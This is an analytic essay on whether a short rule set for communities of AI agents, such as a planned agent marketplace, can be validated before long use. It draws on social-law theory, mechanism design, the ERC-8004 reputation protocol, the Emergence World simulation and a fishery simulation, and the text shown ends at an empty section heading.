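# Can a few governing rules for communities of AI agents be validated before long use?

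## What the question asks

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps. People and companies now use agents to shop, search for information and post on social media, and increasingly the agents deal with each other. Suppose a company will open an online marketplace next month to a thousand agents, which will buy and sell for different owners. The company has to write rules for which agents may enter, what they may offer, what happens to one that cheats, and how the rules themselves can change. Nobody has years of experience running such a marketplace, so the company has no long record to check its draft against.

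Large populations of agents with many owners already exist, though they are new. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz had traced 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 accounts each. A Wiz researcher said he could register a million agents in minutes, and the site had no way to distinguish AI agents from simple scripts. The marketplace company would therefore have to test even the assumption of "a thousand agents of different owners".

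### Agents and communities

The word "agent" is older than language models. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, repeats Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 description of an agent as autonomous, reactive, proactive and socially able. Such an agent acts without step-by-step direction, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative towards its goals and deals with other agents. In the classic systems, a programmer wrote down an agent's beliefs, goals and plans. Agents built on language models get much of their behaviour from training on vast amounts of data, and developers then steer that behaviour with instructions, memory and tools. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, argue that the meaning of "agent" is shifting as a result. This matters for writing rules because one could, in principle,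 read a classic agent's program to work out what it would do once a rule blocked its usual move, whereas one mostly has to test an agent built on a language model to find out.

An agent community is a population of AI agents with their own objectives that interact repeatedly under shared rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter category, the valid agent society, which must have four properties.

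The society's members need individualized objectives, meaning that each agent pursues its own or its user's interest even when that conflicts with other agents or the system as a whole. These objectives can be alike, so trading agents that all seek profit qualify. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that produce one piece of software together do not, because none of them has a goal apart from the software. The society also needs rules and governance, by which Lee and colleagues mean the hosting platform's constraints on what agents may do and see, how disputes are resolved and what happens after a violation. Agents that bargain through improvised channels on the open internet lack such governance, even if they interact often.

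Autonomy requires that the agents make the decisions, though a user may set the high-level goal. Lee and colleagues therefore exclude conventional trading algorithms, which execute strategies that firms wrote, so any society there consists of the firms. The remaining property is scale and complexity, meaning a large population whose sustained interactions produce collective patterns that can't be reduced to the individuals. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few. Commercial chatbots with billions of users don't qualify either, because they form no lasting relations and don't influence one another over time.

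Lee and colleagues think nobody has yet built a society with all four properties, and they find a different gap in each existing system. One simulation reached 10,000 agents, but its designers set the rules and gave the agents cooperative objectives. Market experiments gave agents conflicting profit goals, but often with only two agents and a rigid protocol. Moltbook has many agents, but its public posts don't show how far the agents decide for themselves and how far their users prompt them. This conclusion depends partly on a demanding definition, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. Still, the planned marketplace would aim for all four properties, so if Lee and colleagues are right, the company has no earlier case of the same kind to consult, let alone one that ran for years.

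### Rules that agents can break and rules that they cannot

A rule set is the rules a community starts with, including any rule for changing them. In *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for long runs of simulated agents, the starting rules include a constitution, and agents can propose amendments to it at a virtual town hall. Ghoroghi uses "constitution" more strictly, for higher-order rules that bind every agent, whoever built it, and govern changes to the lower rules. These higher-order rules must also be harder to amend than the lower ones and be enforced by machinery separate from the agents. A rule set may have these two levels or be a flat list.

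A declared rule is one that designers tell agents to follow but that agents can break. In *Emergence World*, for example, each agent's instructions forbid theft but also describe a working tool for stealing credits from another agent.

An enforced rule is one that the surrounding software applies, by blocking an action or by attaching a consequence to it. The platform's designers could have removed the stealing tool, or kept it and fined every thief. (Ghoroghi calls the blocking kind "regimentation" and keeps "enforcement" for detecting and punishing; the wider term covers both.)

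Scholars of human institutions have debated a similar distinction. In *A Grammar of Institutions*, Crawford and Ostrom sort institutional statements into rules, norms and shared strategies. A rule differs from a norm in having an "or else", a consequence for breaking it. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) objects that, except for routine behaviour, one can always assume some "or else", which blurs the distinction. The distinction is easier to make in software, because one can check whether the code blocks or punishes the act. Human law shows that a rule that is only declared may have little effect. *Laws, Norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* describes legal rules that match a society's working rules, legal rules that match them only in combination with social norms, and legal rules with no evident relation to them.

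### Designing, verifying and validating

Rule designers often work backwards from the collective result they want. In mechanism design, a branch of game theory, they look for a game whose self-interested players, each with private information, will end up at that result. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of simulated markets, traces the design of rules for software agents to the "social laws" of Shoham and Tennenholtz in 1995. These are constraints that a designer imposes to remove bad equilibria while leaving agents otherwise free.

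A designer can check a draft rule set in two ways. Verification is checking that the rules meet their stated specification, and validation is gathering evidence that they produce the intended results in the community they are for. Engineers have used this distinction for decades. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* ties verification to the "shall" statements in a product's requirements and validation to the product's purpose in the setting where people will use it. Course slides from UC Irvine, with definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, phrase the two as questions: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" A designer can verify rules by test, by inspection and, in some cases, by formal proof.

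A rule can be implemented correctly, and so pass verification, yet fail validation because it doesn't achieve its purpose. ERC-8004 is a protocol, live since January 2026, through which AI agents register on a blockchain and collect public ratings, so that one agent can judge a stranger before paying it. To prevent self-promotion, its code bars the accounts that own or operate an agent from rating it. The code enforces this correctly, but an owner can open a new account for a trivial sum and praise the agent from there. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined activity on three blockchains up to mid-May. In its analysis, most reviewers behaved like "Sybils", coordinated fake accounts posing as independent people.

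| Blockchain | Reviewers | Share flagged as coordinated fakes | Rated agents with no valid feedback left after removing flagged reviews | Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Averaging ratings has the same problem. The software returns the plain mean of whatever ratings a reader selects, exactly as the specification requires, and a rating can be a number of almost any size. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, an attacker can move the mean to a target *t* with one rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, so for a reader who averages all of them, a single rating of about −155,000 brings the score to zero.

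The flags come from a detection method, not from admissions, and the percentage for BNB Smart Chain is based on 76 reviewers. More importantly, the specification leaves scoring and defence against fake identities to outside services, so the protocol's designers could fairly answer that they never promised a finished trust score. Xiong and colleagues grant this, but point out that the services for vetting reviewers do not exist yet. For now, the rule operates as written but gives buyers who rely on the ratings very little of what it was meant to provide.

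### What "works" can mean

Saying that a rule set works may mean that agents comply with it, that the community survives under it, or that the outcomes are good. For ERC-8004, these three tests give very different results. Agents always comply with the rule on self-rating because the code rejects violations. The community has survived so far, and drew more than 170,000 registrations in about three and a half months. But only 3, 4 and 15 percent of the registered agents on the three blockchains have both a valid registration file and a declared service, and the ratings give a buyer little information.

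The evidence differs too. Anyone with access to the logs can count violations from the first day if the rule is precise enough. Survival takes time to observe, and the useful measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a community fails in the next period given that it has survived so far. This rate can rise or fall with age, so a first month without trouble does not show how risky the thirtieth will be. To judge outcomes, someone must first specify whom they should be good for. If the selling agents in the marketplace keep prices high, buyers lose even if every agent obeys every written rule and the marketplace runs for years.

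### The sceptical argument

Doubts about untried constitutions are old. Burke, in *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, an extract from his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), held that the science of constructing a commonwealth is "not to be taught a priori". A short experience cannot teach it either, he thought, because the real effects of moral causes are not always immediate. A sceptic about rules for AI agents can put the case in four premises:

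1. Whether a rule set is good depends on how the community behaves under it in the long run.
2. Nobody can derive that behaviour from the rules and facts about single agents.
3. The record of human institutions does not carry over to communities of AI agents.
4. Simulations and short trials do not reveal the long-run behaviour.

Therefore nobody can validate a rule set before long use.

Burke advised keeping what had served tolerably for ages and building anew only with proven models in view. The modern sceptic reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Burke did, because the marketplace company has nothing old to keep and, under premise 3, no proven models to follow.

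The long run in premise 1 matters more for survival and outcomes than for compliance in the first weeks. Burke thought that a measure that does harm at first may turn out excellent later, and that "very plausible schemes, with very pleasing commencements," may end in shame. Judging the marketplace by its first month could therefore lead someone to reject a good rule or keep a bad one.

Many current writers share the doubt in premise 2. According to *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), inspecting agents in isolation does not reveal the dynamics of a population. Lee and colleagues agree, and cite experiments in which agents without individual biases developed strong collective ones. But the phrase "facts about single agents" needs care, because some of these facts can predict group behavior. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated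 networks of 1,000 agents, each of which decided whether to share a post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share the post had at most a 1 percent probability of sharing it too. For an agent that saw 20 of 100 share, which is the same fraction, the probability was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were wrong. When Baumann and Starnini questioned single agents with prompts that gave both the number of contacts and the number who had shared, the answers predicted the cascades in the full simulations, including the point at which a post began to spread widely.

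Premise 2 therefore has to mean that no feasible set of single-agent measurements, in context or out of it, is enough to predict how a community will behave over years. If it meant only that tests of an isolated agent fall short, a designer could respond by testing each agent in its context. The agents in that simulation had no memory of earlier decisions and faced one kind of choice, whereas the agents in the marketplace would remember earlier decisions and face many kinds of choice.

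Premise 3 is a claim about external validity, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. Human institutions have long records, but the sceptic suspects that these records depend on things that AI agents lack. Identity is a clear example. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, includes a proof that someone who controls *m* fake identities gains influence at most proportional to *m* × *w*, where *w* is the smallest weight an identity can carry in a vote. The bound holds for both people and agents, but an adversary can make *m* much larger with agents, because a program can start thousands of them at almost no cost. With enough of them, the permitted influence exceeds that of established members. The operator can't simply require proof that each person has only one identity, because existing proofs rest on biometrics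 or social ties, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that neither approach transfers to AI agents. The sceptic extends this point from identity to the whole human record.

The short trials in premise 4 include pilots, which are limited deployments where agents do real work or deal with real people while someone watches and can stop them. The sceptic contrasts these trials with the long-term test, which means observing a community under its rules for as long as the rules have to work, or long enough for slow effects to appear. Researchers have tried longer runs, for example on *Emergence World*. Lee and colleagues describe one way a small trial could mislead. A turn-taking protocol may work perfectly among a few agents but break down among many, as agents learn to get in ahead of the others by flooding the channel.

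The argument works by elimination. It rules out derivation, precedent and trial one at a time, so it also depends on the assumption that partial evidence from all three would not be enough when combined. The meaning of "validation" does not help the sceptic, because NASA allows validation under simulated conditions, at each phase of development, and on models as well as finished products. The sceptic therefore has to show from the premises that rules for agents need years of use before they can be validated.

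The strength of the conclusion depends on what "validate" requires. A sceptic might mean that before long use there is no evidence for one rule set over another, or only that there is too little to rely on a rule set for years. The difference matters to the person with a month to write the marketplace's rules. It makes sense to spend that month finding out which drafts are more likely to work, unless there is no evidence at all and so no reason to prefer one draft to another.

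## Whether having few rules makes them easier to validate

The marketplace company might answer the sceptic by writing only a few rules. A month is too short to test a long code of conduct, but it may be long enough to test five rules. This argument has some merit, but the number of rules is a poor measure of how much there is to test.

### What a short list makes easier

One person can read five rules in a minute and compare each with every other for contradictions. A set of *k* rules has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so five rules require 10 comparisons and twenty require 190. Five rules can also fit in every agent's instructions and still leave room for its task.

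Having fewer rules reduces the experiments needed much more than it reduces the reading. Suppose the company wants to know which of its rules have an effect. If each rule can be on or off, *k* rules give 2^*k* versions of the rule set, which is 32 versions for five rules and 1,048,576 for twenty. *Emergence World* ran its simulated communities for 15 days each. At 15 days per run, testing all 32 versions would take 480 days one after another, or 15 days in parallel. Testing every version of a twenty-rule set would take about 43,000 years of running time.

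Instead of testing every combination, a tester could run the full set of rules and then drop one rule at a time, which takes 21 runs for twenty rules and 6 for five. But this shortcut misjudges rules that back each other up. If either of two rules would prevent a fraud on its own, dropping them one at a time makes both look useless. Even for five rules, the figure of 32 versions is too low, because it counts only whether each rule is on or off, and most rules also have settings, such as the size of a fine. Five rules with ten possible settings each give 100,000 versions.

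A short list of rules is also less likely to fit one test environment by accident. Suppose that no version is any good, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing a simulated trial by luck. With the 32 versions of a five-rule set, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81 percent, so a false success is likely even with five rules. Repeating the trial in a second environment would probably eliminate all the lucky versions of the five-rule set, because their expected number falls from 1.6 to 0.08. With the twenty-rule set, the company should expect about 52,000 lucky versions after the first trial and about 2,600 after the second.

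### What a short list leaves to later judgment

The company can shorten its list of rules by using broad words such as "honestly", but then somebody has to decide later how those words apply to particular cases, and the tests of the list will not have covered those decisions. For example, if the rule is "Sellers must describe their goods honestly", it is unclear whether an agent breaks it by calling a repaired phone "like new", or by answering every question truthfully but never mentioning the cracked screen.

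The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, calls this problem the "open texture" of rules. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover bicycles or roller skates. Hart's explanation is that people who make rules in advance don't know what combinations of facts will arise, and so haven't fully settled what they want. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, they have not yet decided whether quiet matters more than the child's fun. Someone has to make a fresh choice, because the text doesn't contain an answer.

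Hart thought that a rule's wording at least settled the plain cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts a reply from another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, who imagined patriots mounting a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If Fuller was right, a tester can't check even the plain cases from the wording alone. On Hart's view the tester can, and only the other cases are a worry, but there may be many of them in a marketplace, where a seller's agent, unlike most park visitors, has a reason to look for the edge of a rule.

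Economists study the same problem in contracts, which they call incomplete when the terms do not cover every circumstance. If a supply contract has no clause for a port closure, the outcome depends heavily on who has the right to decide. A set of five broad rules is incomplete in the same way, so the company would learn more by testing whoever decides the cases the rules leave open than by testing the rules themselves.

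If the company enforced its rules in code, every case would get an answer without later judgment. Hart's worry about rigid rules would still apply, because such rules settle questions "in advance, but also in the dark". For example, ERC-8004 bans self-rating, and so in effect approved praise from an owner's second account before anyone tried it. Schneider similarly argues in *Constitutional agents for online governance* that once rules are clear, someone will find a way to violate their spirit for private advantage.

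Still, a short list of rules can be specific enough to leave little to decide later. Hart noted that some acts matter so much that few circumstances change how we regard them. That is why the law can have a definite rule against killing, with a few exceptions, instead of a vague duty to respect life. Other subjects, such as what counts as a fair rate in an industry, vary too much for a definite rule, so legislatures often set a general standard and leave a specialist body to write the details. In the marketplace, "no agent may spend more than its owner has deposited" is close to a definite rule, and "prices must be fair" is close to a general standard. Five rules like the one on prices would leave far more to decide later than five like the one on deposits.

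Schneider, who studies online communities, would accept the openness and have an AI agent interpret the rules. He proposes that each community write a readable constitution, which the agent would interpret and carry out with the platform's existing tools. He came to this view reluctantly, having long argued that such communities needed to run on deterministic software, and he acknowledges that an agent's outputs vary even when the prompt doesn't. Under his scheme, the company would have to validate the constitution and the agent together. If it later replaced the agent's underlying model, it could not assume that its earlier evidence still held.

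More text can sometimes reduce the guesswork. Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles for its model Claude with a document that explains the reasons behind them, which Schneider puts at nearly 30,000 words. The comparison is loose, because that document shapes one company's models and not a community of agents with different owners, but it suggests that a developer who had tried a list found it too bare. This makes sense if Fuller was right about purpose, since an interpreter who knows why a rule exists has more to go on in a new case. However, the longer text also has many more places where it could contradict itself.

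### Fewer restrictions or fewer distinctions

So far "few" has meant few sentences. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, worked out two other meanings. A social law is a set of constraints that a designer places on agents. They call it useful if it keeps the system safe and leaves each agent a way to reach each of its goals, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. Several laws may pass this test, so the designer needs another criterion for choosing among them.

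A useful law is *minimal* if removing any one or more of its prohibitions would endanger safety or put some goal out of reach.

A law is *simple* if agents need to draw few distinctions to follow it. To compare two laws, the designer groups an agent's possible situations under each law by which actions are allowed. One useful law is simpler than another if its groups can be made by merging some of the other law's groups without splitting any. Agents with poor sensors can follow simpler laws. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give the example of a driver on a two-lane country road who may overtake only if nothing is coming the other way. At night with bad headlamps, the driver might do better under a complete ban on overtaking.

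Their main example shows how these two aims can conflict. Some robots move around a ring of stations. At each step a robot can move one station clockwise, move one station back, or stay, and two robots at the same station count as a collision. Each robot can see whether the two stations ahead of it and the two behind it are occupied. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz compare two laws:

- **Traffic Law 1:** every robot always moves clockwise.
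- **Traffic Law 2:** a robot may not stay where it is if the station just behind it is occupied, and it may move back only if the two stations behind it are both free.

Both laws prevent collisions and let every robot reach every station. Traffic Law 1 is simple because a robot does the same thing everywhere and needn't look around. It isn't minimal, because it forbids a robot to rest even when nobody is close behind and resting would be safe. Traffic Law 2 is minimal, but a robot has to distinguish three situations: when it must go forward, when it may also stay, and when it may do anything. No law on this ring is both simple and minimal. A law that makes robots distinguish several groups of situations isn't simple, because a designer could replace it with "always clockwise". A useful law that treats all situations alike permits only one move, so it isn't minimal, because the designer could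 allow other moves wherever the neighbouring stations are empty.

Simplicity and minimality don't always conflict. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that a law with five groups of situations is both simple and minimal for robots that start on the border of a square grid.

The one-sentence Traffic Law 1 is easy to test because it forbids almost everything. From any starting arrangement on the ring, it permits exactly one course of events. Under Traffic Law 2, ten robots with free stations behind them have 3^10, or 59,049, possible joint moves at the next step. A marketplace where every agent must sell one product at one price would also be easy to test, but it would be of little use. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, by contrast, value minimal laws because they leave agents more options when their goals or abilities change.

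Designers also have no known fast, general way to prune a long rule set. Given a useful law, deciding whether it stays useful after the designer lifts one prohibition in one situation is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as systems grow. Deciding whether a useful law with a single group exists is also NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give fast algorithms for restricted settings, such as one where each agent's goal is to follow a fixed plan. They also assume that all agents obey, which the company can't assume about its declared rules. In later work on social laws, designers weigh more than restrictions and distinctions. *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ågotnes, 2012) adds the cost of implementing a law and lets the designer rank several objectives, which makes the choice an optimisation problem.

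### Reading the five articles of Emergence World

*Emergence World* provides a real short rule set to read. Every community on the platform began with the same five articles.

| Article | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amendment | Amendments begin as town-hall proposals and need the votes of at least 70% of all agents | Whether dead agents count; what sort of "emergent necessity" justifies a revision |
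| 2. Civic participation | Agents must take part in the billboard, proposals and grant rounds, and vote on their own judgment | How often, and what happens to an agent that doesn't |
| 3. Equality through contribution | Claims of progress need a verifiable artifact or a repeatable demonstration; agents without tangible results lose influence over resources | How much output is enough, over what period, and who decides |
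| 4. Changing identity | Agents may rename, copy or redefine themselves but stay responsible for earlier acts unless a consensus releases them | How copies share a debt; whether "consensus" also means 70% |
| 5. Credits | Agents earn credits through contributions, currently by pitching for grants, and each pitch must link to evidence | Who checks the evidence, and whether a worthless artifact will do |

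With only ten pairs of articles to compare, a reader can find a contradiction before running any simulation. Under Article 2, "silence or non-participation" violates an agent's civic duty, but Article 3 permits silence and treats only stagnation as a breach. An agent that spends a week writing useful code and posts nothing on the billboard has broken Article 2 and complied with Article 3. One could reconcile them by taking "silence" to mean not voting or posting in Article 2 and not talking in Article 3, but ten agents might not all interpret the word that way.

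The 70 percent threshold for amendments also depends on which agents are counted. With ten agents, an amendment needs seven votes, but agents can die on this platform, and one of the communities ended with three. If dead agents still count, three survivors can't pass an amendment. If only living agents count, all three must agree, because 70 percent of three is 2.1. Elsewhere, *Emergence World* describes a vote among the eligible agents present at the town hall, and in that case three votes would be enough at a meeting of four.

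The five articles are also only part of the rule set. None of them forbids theft or violence. Those bans appear in the agents' instructions and in the descriptions of the tools for stealing and punching, and the ban on arson appears in the description of the arson tool. *Emergence World* also lists deception among the prohibited acts, but neither the articles nor the prompt passages it reproduces contain a general ban on lying. Other rules are enforced, for example by software checks that let agents use certain tools only in certain places. Some of these cover gaps in the written rules. Article 4, for instance, lets agents copy themselves, and an agent might hope to gain votes that way, but a new agent can appear only after a successful proposal. A company that tested only the five articles would miss much of what governs the agents.

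### Validating the text or the process that extends it

The list also grew in three communities. Agents in the community running only on Claude Sonnet 4.6 added 32 articles in 15 days. A community with a mixture of models added 15, and one running on Gemini 3 Flash added 12. The communities running on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini added none, but all their agents died before the end, so their unchanged texts don't show that five articles were enough.

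The Claude community's constitution grew from five articles to 37, which raised the number of pairs to compare from 10 to 666. On the first day, its agents ratified twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Both subjects appear among the new articles, so evidence about the original five would have started to go out of date within a day.

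These counts come from one representative run of each community, and the exact numbers would differ in another run. The communities started from the same text, roles and resources, so the reason one constitution reached 37 articles and another 17 has to be the models or chance.

What the company has to validate therefore depends on whether it allows amendments. If it freezes its rules, it can test the text together with whoever interprets it, and accept that some rules will fit badly in cases nobody foresaw. If agents can amend the rules, the starting text may change, so the company has to test the voting rule, the agents who use it and whoever implements the results. On *Emergence World*, a separate language-model agent reviews proposals for clarity and duplication and implements those that pass. Its judgment could matter as much as the wording of Article 1.

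A process for changing rules is harder to test than a fixed text, but a designer can make the task smaller by protecting a few rules from amendment. As Article 1 stands, 70 percent of the agents can change any article, including Article 1 itself, so no feature of the original text is sure to last. If the marketplace software instead blocked any amendment that would let agents seize a buyer's deposit, the company could test that one protection against whatever other rules the agents write. Having few protected rules helps because the company can examine two or three precisely worded ones far more thoroughly than twenty.

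The company could test the rules that agents remain free to change by giving a trial community a steady series of disputes and checking which amendments pass and whether the new rules contradict the old ones. The results would be evidence about how those agents used the amendment process, but agents built on another model might amend the same starting text differently.

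## What can be proved before any agent runs

Contrary to premise 2 of the sceptical argument, researchers have for decades derived parts of a community's long-run behaviour from its rules and from facts about single agents. Given a precise description of what agents can do, a designer can prove that some events never happen under a rule set, or that some goal is out of reach however well the agents behave. The marketplace company could do this in the month before it opens, as long as it knows which assumptions each proof needs.

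### Traffic laws for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) starts from a plan to fill a building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer could plan all the movements, but would have to start again whenever somebody added a robot. The robots could instead negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but then they might be negotiating at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that all the programmers accept a social law in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots meet head-on and they have nothing to negotiate. One can see this without simulating how any robot plans its route.

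The proofs apply to a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is, and it occasionally receives a new destination. Two robots on one square count as a collision.

Their simplest law resembles the "always clockwise" law on the ring of stations. It sends all the robots round one closed loop that passes through every square, and forbids them to stop. All robots advance one square at the same moment, so the distance between any two of them along the loop never changes, and robots that start on different squares never meet. Each robot also visits every square, so it reaches any destination. This argument holds however long the robots run, so nobody needs a long-term test to confirm it. The drawback is that trips can be slow. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot needs 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it.

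A more flexible law lets robots choose their own routes, provided they can see the squares next to them. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and adds detailed rules for movement inside the blocks. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n* steps, plus an amount that becomes negligible on large grids. A trip of length *n* therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid.

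Shoham and Tennenholtz then defined social laws for agents in general. An agent's actions move it from one state to another. Each constraint in a law forbids an action under a certain condition, such as entering a junction when another robot got there first. Laws help because the result of an agent's action depends on what the others do. A car that turns left may crash if there are no traffic rules, but it completes the turn if everybody follows suitable ones. A stricter law makes the results of actions more predictable but leaves fewer actions to choose from.

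In this model, the designer marks the states that agents may need to reach, which Shoham and Tennenholtz call focal states. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a lawful plan that is certain to take it from one to the other. A ban on all movement prevents every collision but fails this test.

### Finding a law and checking one

Finding a useful law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, as with pruning a law. But people can draft a law, along with a plan for each pair of focal states, and a computer can quickly check them. Even a slow search may be acceptable, because the designer runs it once, before the agents start.

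The search becomes fast if an agent's state divides into components that each depend on only a few laws. A robot's position, for example, depends on traffic rules but not on a rule about closing windows. This gives the marketplace company a reason to keep its payment rules separate from its listing rules.

But "fast" here is relative to the number of states, which can be enormous. An agent described by 30 yes-or-no facts has 2^30 possible states, more than a billion. The facts about an agent built on a language model include everything it has read during its task, so the company could analyse only a simplified version of it.

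Like the later work on minimal and simple laws, these results assume that agents obey the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz ended by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) added that when each agent has a different designer, some laws might be irrational to follow. The marketplace is in this position, since a seller's agent will keep a promise to the company only if the seller has a reason to want it to.

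### Guarantees for self-interested agents

Mechanism design doesn't require agents to be obedient. Ghoroghi notes that one classic family of mechanisms makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, meaning that it is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. The simplest example is the second-price auction, where the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose an item is worth 100 to an agent. The table shows what the agent gains from three possible bids, depending on the highest rival bid.

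| Highest rival bid | Agent bids 70 | Agent bids 100 | Agent bids 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | wins, gains 40 | wins, gains 40 | wins, gains 40 |
| 80 | loses, gains 0 | wins, gains 20 | wins, gains 20 |
| 120 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 | wins, loses 20 |

Bidding 100 is never worse than any other bid for an agent that values the item at 100, because its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. The winner pays the highest rival bid, so the agent wants to win exactly when that bid is below 100, and bidding 100 ensures this. The agent doesn't have to know anything about its rivals, and the designer has to know only that the agent wants to gain as much as possible. But the proof establishes only which bid is best, so an agent that misunderstands the auction may still bid 130.

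The guarantee also depends on bidders acting separately. Suppose three agents value an item at 100, 80 and 60. If all bid truthfully, the first agent wins, pays 80 and gains 20. If the first agent instead pays the second 10 to stay out, it wins at a price of 60 and gains 30 after the side payment. The second agent gains 10 instead of nothing, and the seller receives 20 less. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that bidders gain only from the auction, and the side payment breaks that assumption. This is a problem for a company that promised sellers a competitive price, but not for one that cares only about getting the item to the agent that values it most, since that agent still wins.

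A seller can also cheat by bidding 99 from a second account, which makes the first agent pay 99 instead of 80. Truthful bidding is still the agent's best choice, but the price no longer reflects competition between real buyers.

Mechanism design can also be used to prove that some combinations of aims are impossible. Ghoroghi cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item, when it is uncertain who values it more. No rule can guarantee at once that every worthwhile trade happens, that no outsider has to add money, and that neither party loses by taking part.

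In a small example, an item is worth 60 to the seller and 90 to the buyer. If the company fixes the price at 50, the seller refuses and a worthwhile trade fails. If the buyer instead pays the value the seller reports, and the seller receives the value the buyer reports, both do best by telling the truth, for the same reason as in the second-price auction. The trade happens, but the company takes in 60 and pays out 90. If a draft of the marketplace rules promised all three properties, the company could reject it without running any agents. In such cases, Ghoroghi advises asking which property to relax and what would be lost by relaxing it.

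*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves that when contracts cannot distinguish all the future circumstances that matter, as when a supply contract has no clause for a port closure, no common mechanism can eliminate the resulting loss of welfare. This limit is especially relevant to short rule sets.

Proving a positive guarantee for a new marketplace is harder than citing these theorems. Computers can search for mechanisms, but *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, says the shift from approximate to verifiable guarantees is still to come. It forecasts, with medium confidence, that between 2028 and 2032 automated design will produce mechanisms for applied problems with exact guarantees against misreporting. A guarantee may also depend on what agents believe about each other. Ghoroghi points out that a mechanism that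 rewards honesty under one set of beliefs may not do so under another. Many mechanisms have this problem, though the second-price auction does not.

### The arithmetic of a shared fishery

Some proofs need no assumptions about motives, because they concern what is physically possible. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulated fishery that five agents share for up to 12 rounds while writing their own laws in code. Each round the agents catch fish, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's capacity. Every agent needs 7 units a round and can use savings to cover a shortfall, but an agent that still falls short leaves the game for good.

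If a lake is full at capacity *C* and the agents together catch *h*, the remaining *C* − *h* doubles. The lake fills up again if 2(*C* − *h*) is at least *C*, so the agents can sustainably catch up to *C*/2. At a capacity of 100, that is 50, more than the 35 that five agents need. At a capacity of 56, it is 28, exactly enough for four agents.

Suppose the capacity is 56 from the start and nobody has savings. To keep all five agents alive, the group has to catch at least 35 fish every round. Catching 35 in the first round leaves 21, which grow to 42. Catching another 35 in the second round leaves 7, which grow to only 14, too few for the third round. Catching more would deplete the fish sooner, and catching less would starve at least one agent immediately, so no catch limit can keep all five alive, even if every agent obeys it.

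A reserve can save the agents. They catch 28 units a round and draw the missing 7 from the reserve, which uses 84 units over 12 rounds and leaves the lake full at the end. A somewhat smaller reserve would be enough if the agents ran the lake down in the last rounds, but that makes sense only if nobody needs the lake afterwards.

In Rehm's actual games, capacity starts at 100. In two of them it falls by up to 15 a round until it reaches a floor, so agents have a chance to save early. If capacity falls as fast as the rules allow and the agents catch half of it each round, the totals are as follows.

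| Game | Capacity | Total catch in 12 rounds | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 throughout | 600 | 420 |
| Duress | 100, 85, 70, then 65 | 420 | 420 |
| Fatal | 100, 85, 70, then 56 | 379.5 | 420 |

In the duress game, this arithmetic shows that one careful-sounding rule fails and another just works. Under the rule "catch exactly 7 each", the agents save nothing, the stock starts to shrink in round 4, and by round 7 only 30 fish are left for five agents who need 35. Under "catch half of capacity and save what you don't need", the group saves 22.5 units in the first two rounds. It then falls 2.5 units short in each of the last nine rounds, which uses up the savings exactly.

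In the fatal game, the same policy leaves the group 40.5 units short, and Rehm designed the game so that no harvest plan can feed all five to the end. He also ran a version with a treasury of 100 units, which more than covers the gap and makes survival possible, but communities of language-model agents avoided starvation in only 27.5 percent of runs.

### Rules that software enforces

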